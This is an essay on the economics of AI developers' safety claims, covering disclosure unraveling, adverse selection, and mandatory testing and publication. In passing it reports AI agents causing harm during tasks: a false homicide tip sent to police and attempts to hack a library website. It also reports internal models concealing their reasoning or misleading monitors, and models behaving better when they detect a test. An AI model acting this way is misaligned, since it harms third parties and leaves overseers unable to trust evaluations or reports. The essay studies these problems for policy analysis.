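# Disclosure and pooling of AI developers' safety claims

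## What AI developers know about safety and outsiders do not

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train large AI models and sell access to them. A developer tests a model, and often uses it internally, before selling access to it. In doing so, the company learns things about the model's dangers that outsiders cannot learn without its help. Economists call this an *information asymmetry*, where one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. The textbook example is a used-car dealer who knows which cars break down. With AI, the hidden quality is safety, which means roughly how unlikely the system is to do serious harm, whether through its own errors or through misuse.

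Outsiders learn how safe an AI system is mostly from what its developer tells them. A *safety claim* is any statement by a developer about the risks of its system or the strength of its safeguards, such as a test score or a published policy. Developers make many such claims voluntarily, and governments have begun to require a few. Whether a requirement leaves outsiders better informed depends on what the developer already knew and how much of it anyone else can check.

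### What each side can see

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the safety information that developers hold and could report. The list includes evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses, and the results of internal tests such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. It also includes the information a company has the least reason to volunteer, namely the occasions on which its own safety procedures failed or staff did not adopt them.

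The gap between what developers and outsiders know is widest for models that a company uses internally but has not released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer could report about such a model: how long it runs without a human steering it, who has access to it, and whether anyone has tried to make it fool its monitors. Internal use before release is common. Anthropic described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the company also used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in-house before releasing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

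Outsiders can learn about a released system whatever its developer does, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal systems produce no such information. Regulators cannot even work out on their own which internal systems exist. These systems may well run with fewer safeguards too, since companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request.

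That was a fair description in January 2026. Since then outsiders have seen a few signals, because AI agents (models that take actions on a computer rather than just answer questions) have acted on other people's websites. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the dates of one such case. On July 18 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company had set to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the episode on October 9, nearly twelve weeks later. Until then, the only trace outside the company looked like junk mail. The dates do not show how long Anthropic took to notice what had happened and how long it took to decide to publish it.

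Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an incident under investigation may turn out to be trivial and the larger figure covers more than one company. But the investigators can find out what share of the tens of thousands matters, while customers and insurers cannot.

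Staff at AI developers hold some of this knowledge. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relays an Axios story, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. This testimony is second-hand, and outsiders have no way to test it.

Developers' own knowledge of safety is limited. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that neural networks are hard to interpret even for the people who build them, so a developer may be sincerely overconfident. The problem remains. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from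 test results that hold much beyond the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models have started to detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Disclosure can give outsiders the developer's knowledge, but it cannot close the gap between what the developer believes and the truth.

Outsiders need safety information for different reasons. A business customer wants to know whether a system will fail at the job it was bought for. An insurer has to put a price on losses, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that some insurers exclude AI harms because nobody has characterized the risks well enough. Investors face a similar problem. A regulator may need to trace the steps that led to an accident, and a developer wants to know whether its competitors are cutting corners before it decides whether to do the same. *Toward Trustworthy AI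 Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) raises both questions. A system can also affect members of the public who never use it.

### The forms a safety claim takes

Developers' safety arguments rest mostly on five kinds of claim. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest for an outsider to check, though much depends on the details of each document.

| Form of claim | What it is | What an outsider can check |
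|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A model's result on a fixed set of test problems | Anyone with access to the model can rerun a public benchmark. Nobody outside can do so for an unreleased model |
| Outside evaluation | A test or review by a third party, sometimes with access to non-public material | The evaluator checks some of the evidence. Everyone else relies on the evaluator |
| Published safety framework | A company policy on which dangers call for which precautions | The text and any later changes to it, but seldom whether staff followed it |
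| System card | The report that a developer issues with a new model, with test results and known risks | Results on public tests, but not results on internal ones, nor what the developer left out |
| Safety case | A structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough | Whether the argument hangs together, but rarely the evidence beneath it |

In their 2020 paper, Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and evidence can bear on whether it is true. A promise to follow a stated protocol for handling data is verifiable, but a promise to act in line with society's interests is barely verifiable, if at all. They complain that too much of what developers say resembles the second promise.

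The definition in economic theory is stricter. A *verifiable claim* is one that outsiders can check, so that the developer can withhold it but cannot falsify it undetected. A developer with bad news can say what a safe developer would say if its claims are unverifiable, but if they are verifiable, it can hide the news only by staying silent. Other people can then ask why it is silent, and much of the theory of disclosure depends on that question.

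Verifiable claims can mislead too, even when every number is correct, if a company publishes its favorable results and withholds the others. Brundage and colleagues observe in their 2026 audit paper that readers can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. NPR found that system cards give little detail behind their results, and that there is no common standard for what evaluators' reports include. Readers also need some expertise to use what is published. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was plainly alarming to anyone who knew how to read one. The card's lead writer, David Robinson, has since resigned from OpenAI, saying that AI companies are not nearly careful enough.

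Whether a claim can be verified also depends on who is checking and how long they have. An evaluator with access to a company's records can check things that the public cannot, but time may be short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before release, while a voluntary standard among evaluators describes twenty or more as often necessary. The strictest kind of audit in the 2026 paper, which could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet technically feasible.

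### Why use does not soon reveal safety

For many products, the maker's greater knowledge of safety matters little, because buyers find out whether the product works and tell others. Askell and colleagues set out the standard argument that markets reward safety: if buyers can learn how safe a product is, before the sale or from the harm it does afterwards, they will pay less for a dangerous one, and its maker will lose sales and reputation. Buyers of AI systems learn slowly. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, note that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after using it, and this is true even of everyday accuracy, where failures are frequent.

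Severe harms are rare, so a period without one is very weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a developer's system has either a 1% or a 5% chance of causing a severe accident in a given year, and outsiders think the two equally likely. After a year without an accident, the probability that the risk is 1% is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. After ten years without one, it is still only 60%.

A signal's *informativeness* is the share of the variance in true quality that it explains. In the same example, the variance of the risk is 0.0004 and the variance of the yearly outcome (accident or none) is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, so the outcome explains 0.0004 / 0.0291, or about 1.4%, of the variance in risk. A claim that safe and unsafe developers make equally often has an informativeness of zero, and one that reveals the risk exactly has an informativeness of 100%.

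An accident would be far more informative, since it would raise the probability that the system is the riskier one to 83%, but by then the harm is done. Askell and colleagues make this objection to any policy of wait and see, and it is strongest where the failure could be catastrophic or irreversible. Developers also change their models too often for anyone to observe the same system through ten accident-free years. Near misses happen more often than disasters and people would learn more from them, but it is mainly the developer who sees them.

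When harm occurs, its cause may be hard to trace. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medicine, where a doctor and an AI system may both have contributed to a decision, and argues that secrecy about testing makes liability even harder to assign. Some harms are diffuse, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and no single company is accountable for them. Even a simple hacking attempt can be hard to attribute. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June 2026. According to the Associated Press, Transluce thought the pattern was consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link the two.

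The library and the Philadelphia police website were presumably not customers. Better information would not solve the problem that AI systems can harm people who don't buy them. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether an accused person will reoffend before trial. Courts buy it, but its biases harm the accused. Even a buyer who knew everything about a system's safety would pay only for the part that protects the buyer. Customer demand alone may therefore not reward safety, or may reward the wrong part of it, such as reliability at office work rather than resistance to misuse by hackers.

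Developers do face some pressure to make their systems safe. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that large companies already treat AI risk as business risk and hold back from adopting systems whose risks they cannot measure. To keep up sales, some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. These put the provider's own money at risk, but they do nothing about harms that nobody can trace to a particular system. Developers also face lawsuits and regulators, and many of their employees care about the consequences of their work. These pressures give a careful developer some reason to show that it is careful, provided that a careless one cannot make the same claim while spending less. Brundage and colleagues (2026) fear that careless developers can do so.

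### Two meanings of "unravel" and two of "pool"

That fear is an old one in economics, where "unravel" describes two processes with opposite results. A market unravels when it shrinks. In George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car trade, which *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarizes, buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer an average price, and sellers of good cars find it too low and leave. Good sellers are driven out, and buyers know no more than before. This is called the *adverse-selection spiral* here. Silence unravels when firms with good news publish it and firms with middling news follow so as not to pass for the worst, until only the worst have anything to gain by keeping quiet. Nearly every firm's quality then becomes known. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this argument in 1981, and it is called *disclosure unraveling* here. Erlei and colleagues draw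 on both ideas in a single paper, so readers have to tell from context which is meant.

The word "pool" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. In a *pooling equilibrium*, firms of different quality behave alike, so outsiders cannot tell them apart. A *common pool* is a shared scheme of testing or disclosure, voluntary or compulsory, with the same rules for every member. Insurers also speak of a *risk pool*, a group that shares its losses, which spreads the cost of accidents but need not reveal who is likely to cause them. A common pool can produce a pooling equilibrium. If a law requires every developer to publish a safety framework and they all publish much the same one, every developer has taken part but outsiders have not learned which is safer. If the law instead requires them all to take the same demanding test and publish the result, good or bad, outsiders might be able to rank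 them.

A mandate can therefore keep firms from opting out and still leave everyone unable to tell them apart. The question for AI is whether requiring developers to join makes their safety claims more informative, and if so, under what rules.

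## Two ways a market can unravel

Suppose that five developers sell AI systems that differ only in safety. Safer systems cost more to supply, and the five cost their developers 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Buyers value each system at 1.2 times its cost, so all five sales are worth making and together would create a gain of 30. Buyers know these figures but cannot tell which developer is which, and they bid against one another until the price equals the value they expect. Below, "40" means the developer whose system costs 40, and likewise for the others.

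### If nobody can check the claims

All five developers will claim to be the safest, so buyers ignore the claims and pay for average safety. The developers' average cost is 30, which makes the price 36. The developers with costs of 40 and 50 would lose money at that price, so they leave. The remaining three have an average cost of 20, so the price drops to 24 and the developer with a cost of 30 leaves. The price then falls to 18, which is too low for the developer with a cost of 20. The developer with a cost of 10 then sells alone at 12, and 28 of the possible gain of 30 is lost.

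This adverse-selection spiral follows Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose own example has an even worse outcome. Its used cars vary continuously in quality from 0 to 2, and buyers value each at one and a half times its worth to its owner. At a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than p to them. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so buyers value them at 3p/4 on average, which is less than p. Buyers would overpay at any price, so nobody sells a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

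The spiral is not inevitable. Autor (2004) gives an example with two kinds of used car in an MIT lecture, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*. Good cars are worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to their owners, and lemons are worth half as much to each. If at most 40% of the cars are lemons, a random car is worth at least $1,600 to a buyer, so the owners of good cars will sell. If half are lemons, a random car is worth only $1,500, and the good cars leave the market. Similarly, all five developers would stay if buyers valued each system at 5/3 of its cost or more, because 5/3 of 30 is 50.

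Customers buy AI systems mainly for their capabilities, and many probably value them at far more than the cost of making them safe. A careful developer whose buyers won't pay for its care will therefore probably take less care rather than shut down. Akerlof begins his paper with this incentive. When buyers judge a seller by the average of a group, a seller who improves quality raises the average for everyone and keeps only a fraction of the benefit. Suppose all five developers stayed in the market at a price of 36. If the developer with safety of 50 cut it to 10, it would save 40, while the average would fall by 8 and the price by only 9.6.

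### If anyone can check them at no cost

Now suppose every developer has a free and trustworthy way to publish its figure. It can stay silent, but it cannot lie. Buyers start by paying 36 for the system of a silent developer. Developer 50 can get 60 by publishing and developer 40 can get 48, so both publish. The silent developers now average 20 and buyers pay them 24, so developer 30 publishes to get 36. Only developers 10 and 20 are still silent, and buyers pay them 18, so developer 20 publishes to get 24. Developer 10 gets 12 whether it publishes or not. All five developers sell, the whole gain of 30 is realized, and informativeness is 100%.

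| Price of a system that buyers cannot identify | Who leaves if nobody can check | Who publishes if anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 40 and 50 | 40 and 50 |
| 24 | 30 | 30 |
| 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | Nobody, and 10 sells | Nobody, and 10 sells |

The price falls through the same four figures in both cases, and the same developers act at each step. Autor calls the two results roughly inverse. Bad products lower the price of good ones in the first case, while good products lower the price of bad ones in the second. The cases differ only in whether sellers can credibly disclose and what disclosure costs them.

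*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey by Dranove and Jin (2010), traces the word "unraveling" to a labor-market example by Viscusi in 1978. Grossman and Hart applied the idea to takeover bids in 1980. A year later, Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that unraveling requires neither competition nor a series of steps. In his example, a single seller of boxed apples may say nothing about the number in a box but may not lie. If the seller says that a box holds at least six apples, it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the box is empty.

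If a good seller and a bad seller made the same vague statement, buyers would pay both a price between the two values, and the good seller could get more by stating its exact quality. So no two sellers of different quality can make the same statement in equilibrium. Buyers only need to be able to reason about why a seller chose its words, even if they have no past experience with it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. His game also permits an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets this outcome aside because a buyer who received precise information would hardly ignore it. In the remaining outcome, the salesman discloses everything because the buyer treats anything missing with "extreme skepticism".

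### What full disclosure depends on

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result and call them "often strong". For AI safety they come down to five:

- Outsiders can check what a firm publishes.
- Publishing costs the firm next to nothing.
- Outsiders know that the firm has the information.
- Outsiders read silence as the worst news possible, and know how bad that could be.
- Everyone ranks the firms in the same order, and a firm always gains by ranking higher.

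If outsiders cannot check the claims, the market has the problem Akerlof described, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. AI developers make both checkable and uncheckable claims, often in the same document, so unraveling may lead to credible disclosure of public benchmark scores but not of internal test results.

Grossman thought a warranty could sometimes substitute for a claim that nobody can check. A buyer cannot verify how well a car is built but can see it break down, and a seller that declines to cover breakdowns in full shows that it expects some. The argument works only if both sides can observe the failure and the buyer's conduct did not cause it. Some everyday failures of AI systems may meet these conditions, but most severe harms do not, because they are hard to trace and often fall on people who did not buy the system.

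### When publishing has a cost

Suppose publishing costs each developer 7. Developer 50 ends up with 53 and developer 40 with 41, so both still publish and sell. Developer 30 would be left with 29 if it published and at most 24 if it stayed silent. Both are less than its system costs, so it leaves. Developer 20 also leaves, because it would get only 17 by publishing and 18 by staying silent. Developer 10 sells at 12. Both kinds of unraveling have happened in one market, since the best developers have identified themselves by publishing and the middling ones have left. Autor finds the same split among paintings that are worth 50% more to buyers than to their owners. If an appraisal costs $5,000, owners never appraise a painting worth less than $10,000 to them, and they cannot sell it without an appraisal.

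A developer that has already trained its model has spent much of the money, so it may have no reason to leave the market. If all the costs in the example lie in the past, developer 30 also publishes, because it gets 29 by publishing and would get 24 by staying silent. Developers 10 and 20 stay silent and sell at 18 each. When disclosure is costly, the usual result is that only firms above some level of quality disclose, which Dranove and Jin credit to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982). Outsiders can still infer from a developer's silence that its quality is low, but they can no longer tell how low.

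A large AI developer needs almost no staff time to publish a figure it already has, but what the figure reveals may do it more harm. An account of how testers got round a safeguard could help attackers, and details of a test could help competitors. The harm is probably greatest when the news is bad, and bad news is what unraveling is supposed to make developers disclose.

Lawsuits are another such cost. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites a model by Marinovic and Varas in which a drug company may keep quiet about possible health risks for fear of litigation, and good news can go unpublished as a result. Grossman worried that sellers would instead disclose too much. Where the law requires them to disclose every material fact, buyers can sue after any accident and claim that the seller left something out. Sellers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous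 amount, much of it irrelevant, so buyers can no longer pick out what matters.

A firm may also withhold a good result because publishing it would make silence harder to explain if a later result is bad, according to work by Grubb that Jin and colleagues cite. AI developers release new models every few months, so they face this problem more often than most manufacturers. A developer that publishes a flattering score for one model will have to publish the next model's score or explain why it hasn't.

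### When a firm may have nothing to report

Milgrom noticed that buyers in his model can verify both the data the salesman reports and his statement that he has reported everything he knows. He suggested relaxing the second assumption but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Economists cite him for the answer that investors do not know whether the manager has such information. A silent manager may be hiding a bad forecast or may have no forecast.

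Suppose developers' true scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A share p of developers have run the test and know their scores. The rest have not run it and cannot prove that they haven't. Outsiders pay each developer according to the score they expect it to have. Developers that know they scored below some cut-off t will stay silent, and outsiders will be unable to distinguish them from those that have not run the test.

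The silent group therefore has two parts. A share 1−p of all developers has no score, and their true scores average 50. A share pt/100 is hiding a score, and those scores average t/2. The average for the whole silent group is:

(50(1−p) + pt²/200) / ((1−p) + pt/100)

A developer that scored exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 200(1−p)t − 10,000(1−p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

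t = 100(√(1−p) − (1−p))/p

| Share of developers with a result (p) | Cut-off (t) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 33 | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 0.96 | 17 | 20% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 90% | 97% |

Even a little doubt about whether developers have a test result lets many low scorers stay silent. When a quarter of developers have no result, every developer that scored below 33 can stay silent. Cutting that quarter to 4% only halves the cut-off, because the cut-off depends on the square root of the share without a result. Even when 99% of developers have a result, those that scored below 9 still stay silent. The doubt also hurts developers that have not run the test. When a quarter have no result, a developer that would have scored 80 gets the same price as one that scored 33.

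How much this matters for AI depends on the claim. Outsiders can safely assume that a large developer has run the best-known benchmarks, so p is close to 1 and a missing score looks bad. They know much less about whether it has measured how often a model tries to fool its monitors, or counted near misses during internal use, so a developer with an alarming result can look the same as one that never checked. Press reports can reduce this uncertainty. After the September 2026 reports of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily suggest that it had nothing to report.

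Competitors can also reduce doubt about whether a firm has information to disclose. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, describe how other banks published the level of default on their Third World loans after Citibank did, and how other waste companies followed when Chambers Development announced a write-off. They probably followed because the first announcement showed investors that such figures existed and that similar firms probably had them too. When an AI developer publishes a new kind of test result, it likewise suggests that its competitors have similar results. All this assumes that chance determines whether a developer has a result, but a developer can also choose not to run the test. That choice matters most under a mandate.

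### When outsiders misread silence

If buyers do not grow suspicious of silence, disclosure stops early. Suppose they keep treating a silent developer as average and paying it 36. Developers 40 and 50 publish, but 30 gains nothing by joining them, and 10 and 20 earn far more by staying silent. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people are skeptical enough.

Even a very suspicious buyer can underestimate how unsafe a product might be. Suppose buyers wrongly believe that no developer's safety is below 30. They assume that a silent developer's safety is 30 and pay 36, so developers at 10 and 20 again sell as if they were at 30. The belief protects the whole industry, and a firm that corrected it might hurt itself along with its competitors. Dranove and Jin use this argument, from Milgrom and Roberts, to explain why all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm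 of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. AI developers may have a similar reason. Severe accidents are rare enough that outsiders have little experience of how bad a system can be, and a developer that published frightening results could lower confidence in its own products as well as its competitors'.

Readers also have limited time. In a second version of his game, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only some of the data. The salesman reports his best items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The report is still informative, because a good product's best results tend to be better than a bad product's. But the buyer has to know how many results there were. The best five results out of forty mean something different from the best five out of four hundred, and someone reading about a developer's internal tests seldom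 knows the total.

Some buyers cannot use even a truthful certificate. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two AI companies that each choose between a fast, error-prone system and a slower, more reliable one. A company that chooses the reliable system can buy an honest certificate, but only some users understand it. Buyers as a whole see an advantage equal to the value of reliability times the share who understand the certificate, minus the loss from the delay. If reliability is worth 10 to each user, the loss from the delay is 3 and a quarter of users understand, the advantage is 2.5 − 3, or −0.5, so the better product looks slightly worse. For some values in the model, both companies choose the error-prone system even though society would be better off if one chose the reliable system. The model is not based on data and does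 not let buyers draw conclusions from a missing certificate. Its mechanism is plausible for the general public, but less so for a large company that can hire someone to read the certificate.

### When looking safer does not pay

A firm can also lose by revealing that it is good. Dranove and Jin describe a model by Board (2009) in which two competing sellers may keep quiet even though disclosure is free. If buyers learn that two products are nearly equal, they choose by price, and both sellers have to charge less. This can happen in a textbook model of price competition that leaves out production costs and assumes that buyers differ in how much they care about quality. A seller of quality 40 with a rival of quality 50 can charge 2.5, while the rival charges 6.25. If buyers believe that the weaker product has a quality of only 20, the prices rise to 3.3 and 16.7. The weaker seller loses a few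 customers but earns about 19% more, and the stronger one earns more than twice as much. The argument requires a small number of large sellers, which AI has. It also requires customers who choose between them on safety, and it is not clear that many do.

The very best firms may stay silent for another reason, called *countersignaling*, an idea that Jin and colleagues credit to Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002). It arises when outsiders already have rough information of their own. Suppose that developers can publish only a pass in a test that 30, 40 and 50 would all pass, and that press coverage lets buyers tell 50 from 10 but not 30 from 10. Developer 30 needs the pass to distinguish itself from 10, but 50 does not, and publishing it might suggest that 50 was worried about being mistaken for a worse developer. The best and worst developers are then both silent, so outsiders cannot treat silence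 as bad news. A pass-or-fail badge for AI safety could have this effect, whereas an exact score would give 50 much less reason to stay silent.

The assumption that everyone ranks firms in the same order may be the hardest to defend for AI. In Grossman's model, a product can have many characteristics, but all buyers agree on what each combination is worth. If one AI system is better at refusing to help hackers and another makes fewer mistakes in office work, a regulator and a business customer could rank them in opposite orders. Unraveling might still happen separately for each characteristic that buyers would pay to improve. But customers have little reason to pay to protect other people, so a developer gains little by proving that its system refuses to help hackers, and loses little by keeping quiet if the system performs badly.

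Outsiders also have to know what to ask. In a footnote, Grossman says that his theorem fits cases where a few specific facts matter to the buyer, who can ask for them. It fits less well where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the countless possible defects of a house. AI systems keep failing in ways that few people had thought of. An insurer that asked Anthropic for safety information in August 2026 would hardly have thought to ask whether a model had sent the police a false tip about a homicide, so it could not have inferred anything from Anthropic's silence about it.

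## What compulsory participation changes in theory

When developers volunteer too little, a government can compel them. It can impose four different duties, and a single law may combine several:

- to run safety tests
- to publish the results that a developer already holds
- to use the same test as every other developer
- to use a *certifier* that the developer did not choose, meaning a third party that tests or audits a firm and reports the result to others

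These duties address different failures. The earlier example helps to compare them. In it, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders cannot tell which three quarters of developers have a result. The half of developers that stays silent consists of the quarter without a result and those with a result below 33.

The variance of the scores is 100²/12, or 833. Outsiders know the score of every developer that publishes, so they are uncertain only about the silent half. They expect a silent developer to score 33, and the average squared error of that guess is 741. Averaged over all developers, the squared error is half that, or 370, which is 44% of the variance. What outsiders see explains the other 56%, or exactly 5/9.

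### What each duty repairs

If every developer must run the test and outsiders trust that it has, a developer with a low score can no longer pass for one that never ran it. The cut-off falls to zero, every developer but the worst gains by publishing, and informativeness reaches 100%, even though the law does not require publication. But a developer will still keep quiet if publishing costs it too much or if customers do not hold silence against it.

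Regulators also have to say which tests to run. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give two American examples of how narrow such rules can be. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress stands up to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is poisonous. Regulators know much less about how AI systems fail than about how mattresses burn, which they have had a long time to learn.

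A duty to publish makes low scorers disclose their results, however customers would have interpreted their silence. If the same three quarters of developers go on testing, outsiders learn all of their scores and know that the rest have none, so informativeness rises from 56% to 75%. The duty is most useful where customers do not know that there is a risk to disclose. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a single seller, some of whose customers do not know that the product might harm them. The more such customers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose, and a regulator may want to intervene.

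Publication can also cost more than it is worth. Dranove and Jin credit Jovanovic with showing that a mandate is wasteful if the cost of disclosure is the only reason for silence. In the market of five developers where publishing costs 7 and all other costs have already been paid, developers 10 and 20 stay silent and sell at 18 each. A duty to publish would cost the two a total of 14, and buyers would learn only which one is which. That information could still be useful to people who bear the system's risk without buying it.

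Requiring a common test addresses the problem of developers picking tests they expect to do well on. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose the test. A planner could give buyers more information and waste less money on testing by raising the standard for a pass.

Even with a common test, a developer may be able to shop for a lenient certifier or a lucky result. Dranove and Jin describe work by Skreta and Veldkamp in which sellers collect several ratings and publish the best, so published ratings are too high even though every rating agency is unbiased. Suppose three certifiers are each equally likely to score a system 10 points too high, 10 points too low or exactly right. The best of the three scores will be 6.7 points too high on average. Outsiders could subtract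 this if they knew that every developer had tried three certifiers, but they seldom know how many a developer tried. If someone else assigns the certifier, the developer gets only one score and cannot pick the best of several.

| Duty | Failure it repairs | Informativeness in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56% |
| To test | Outsiders cannot tell a developer that is hiding a result from one that has none | 100%, if publishing is free and outsiders read silence as bad news |
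| To publish results already held | Low scorers stay silent | 75%, if the same developers go on testing |
| To use a common test and publish the result | Developers choose flattering tests, and outsiders cannot compare the results | Depends on the accuracy of the test |
| To use an assigned certifier | Developers shop for the most favorable result | Depends on the accuracy and incentives of the certifier |

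### A noisy common test

A perfect compulsory test would explain all of the variance in safety, but real tests make errors. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) provides a convenient model of these errors, in which the certifier finds the true quality with some probability and otherwise reports a random draw from the same range of qualities.

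Outsiders who know this will discount the result. If the test is right 60% of the time and a developer scores 100, their best estimate of its safety moves only 60% of the way from the average of 50 to 100, which puts it at 80. Because the estimates vary only 0.6 times as much as the scores, the test explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in safety. A test that is right 75% of the time explains 56%, about as much as voluntary disclosure did, and one that is right 90% of the time explains 81%.

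If a common test is less accurate than that and replaces the developers' own tests, outsiders know less than they did before the law. The law would still look like a success if judged by its participation rate, which rises from half of developers to all of them.

This comparison favors voluntary disclosure because it assumes that developers' own tests are exact. If those tests are also right only 60% of the time, voluntary disclosure explains 5/9 of 36%, or 20%, and the compulsory test is clearly better. So the case for a common test depends on how accurate it is compared with the tests it replaces. A developer can examine its own model more closely than anyone else, but it also has more reason to design a test that the model will pass.

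But the law can require the common test as a minimum and still let developers publish more. Suppose all developers take the common test, which is right 60% of the time, and the results are public. The three quarters of developers that also have an exact score of their own then decide whether to publish it. With this extra step, informativeness in the example is about 70%, compared with 36% for the common test alone and 56% for voluntary disclosure alone.

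The floor does change which developers publish their own scores. A developer that got 0 on the common test will publish its own score unless that score is below 7, because almost anything looks better than the public result. A developer lucky enough to get 100 will hide any score below 59, whereas without the common test it would hide only scores below 33. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) studies an outsider who can run a limited test and must trade off learning from the test against encouraging the firm to disclose. The outsider does best with a test whose results are partly random.

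Official testing can crowd out testing by others too. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, point out that firms have a reason to test rivals' products, since proof of a violation can get a product blocked. When a regulator tests, competitors test less, and firms may then make less effort to comply. Leaving testing to competitors works in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high quality. The large AI developers roughly fit that description, but they can test one another's models only after release.

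### Why a duty to publish may discourage testing

So far, the share of developers that test has stayed at three quarters in the example. Under a duty to publish, informativeness equals that share. If the share fell below 56%, outsiders would know less than they did without the law. That would require only about one in four testers to stop testing.

A law requiring developers to publish their test results would give them a reason to stop testing. Without the law, an untested developer gets a price of 33, while a tested one gets the higher of its own score and 33, which averages 56. Testing is therefore worth about 22 to a developer. With the law, outsiders know that a silent developer has no result, so they pay it 50. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, so it also gets 50 on average. It gains nothing from testing, and even a small cost would deter it.

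In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reach a result they call paradoxical, that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller that says it has not tested cannot convince buyers that it isn't hiding bad results, so it might as well test and publish. A mandate makes the seller's claim believable because the seller would have to disclose any results it had.

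Polinsky and Shavell reach a milder result in a richer model, where each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how much harm its product does. Testing still has some value to a firm under a mandate, because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price. But it is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Society can be better off under either rule, because a mandate lets consumers see bad results, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and some of them find good results that help consumers too.

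Polinsky and Shavell note that the difficulty would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. A duty to publish is therefore much safer when it comes with a duty to test. A duty to publish also depends on the state being able to find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell think a state may be able to do this with subpoenas and testimony under oath, whereas a private auditor probably could not.

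Economists disagree about whether less testing is bad. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, agrees that sellers test more when they can withhold the results, but concludes that they test too much and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. The example shows how sellers can test too much. Part of the extra 22 that a developer earns by testing comes from the lower price that outsiders pay to developers that have not tested. If nobody acts on the results, the money spent on tests is wasted. Safety tests are usually more useful, because a developer can fix a flaw that it finds, or a customer can avoid using the system for a task it does badly.

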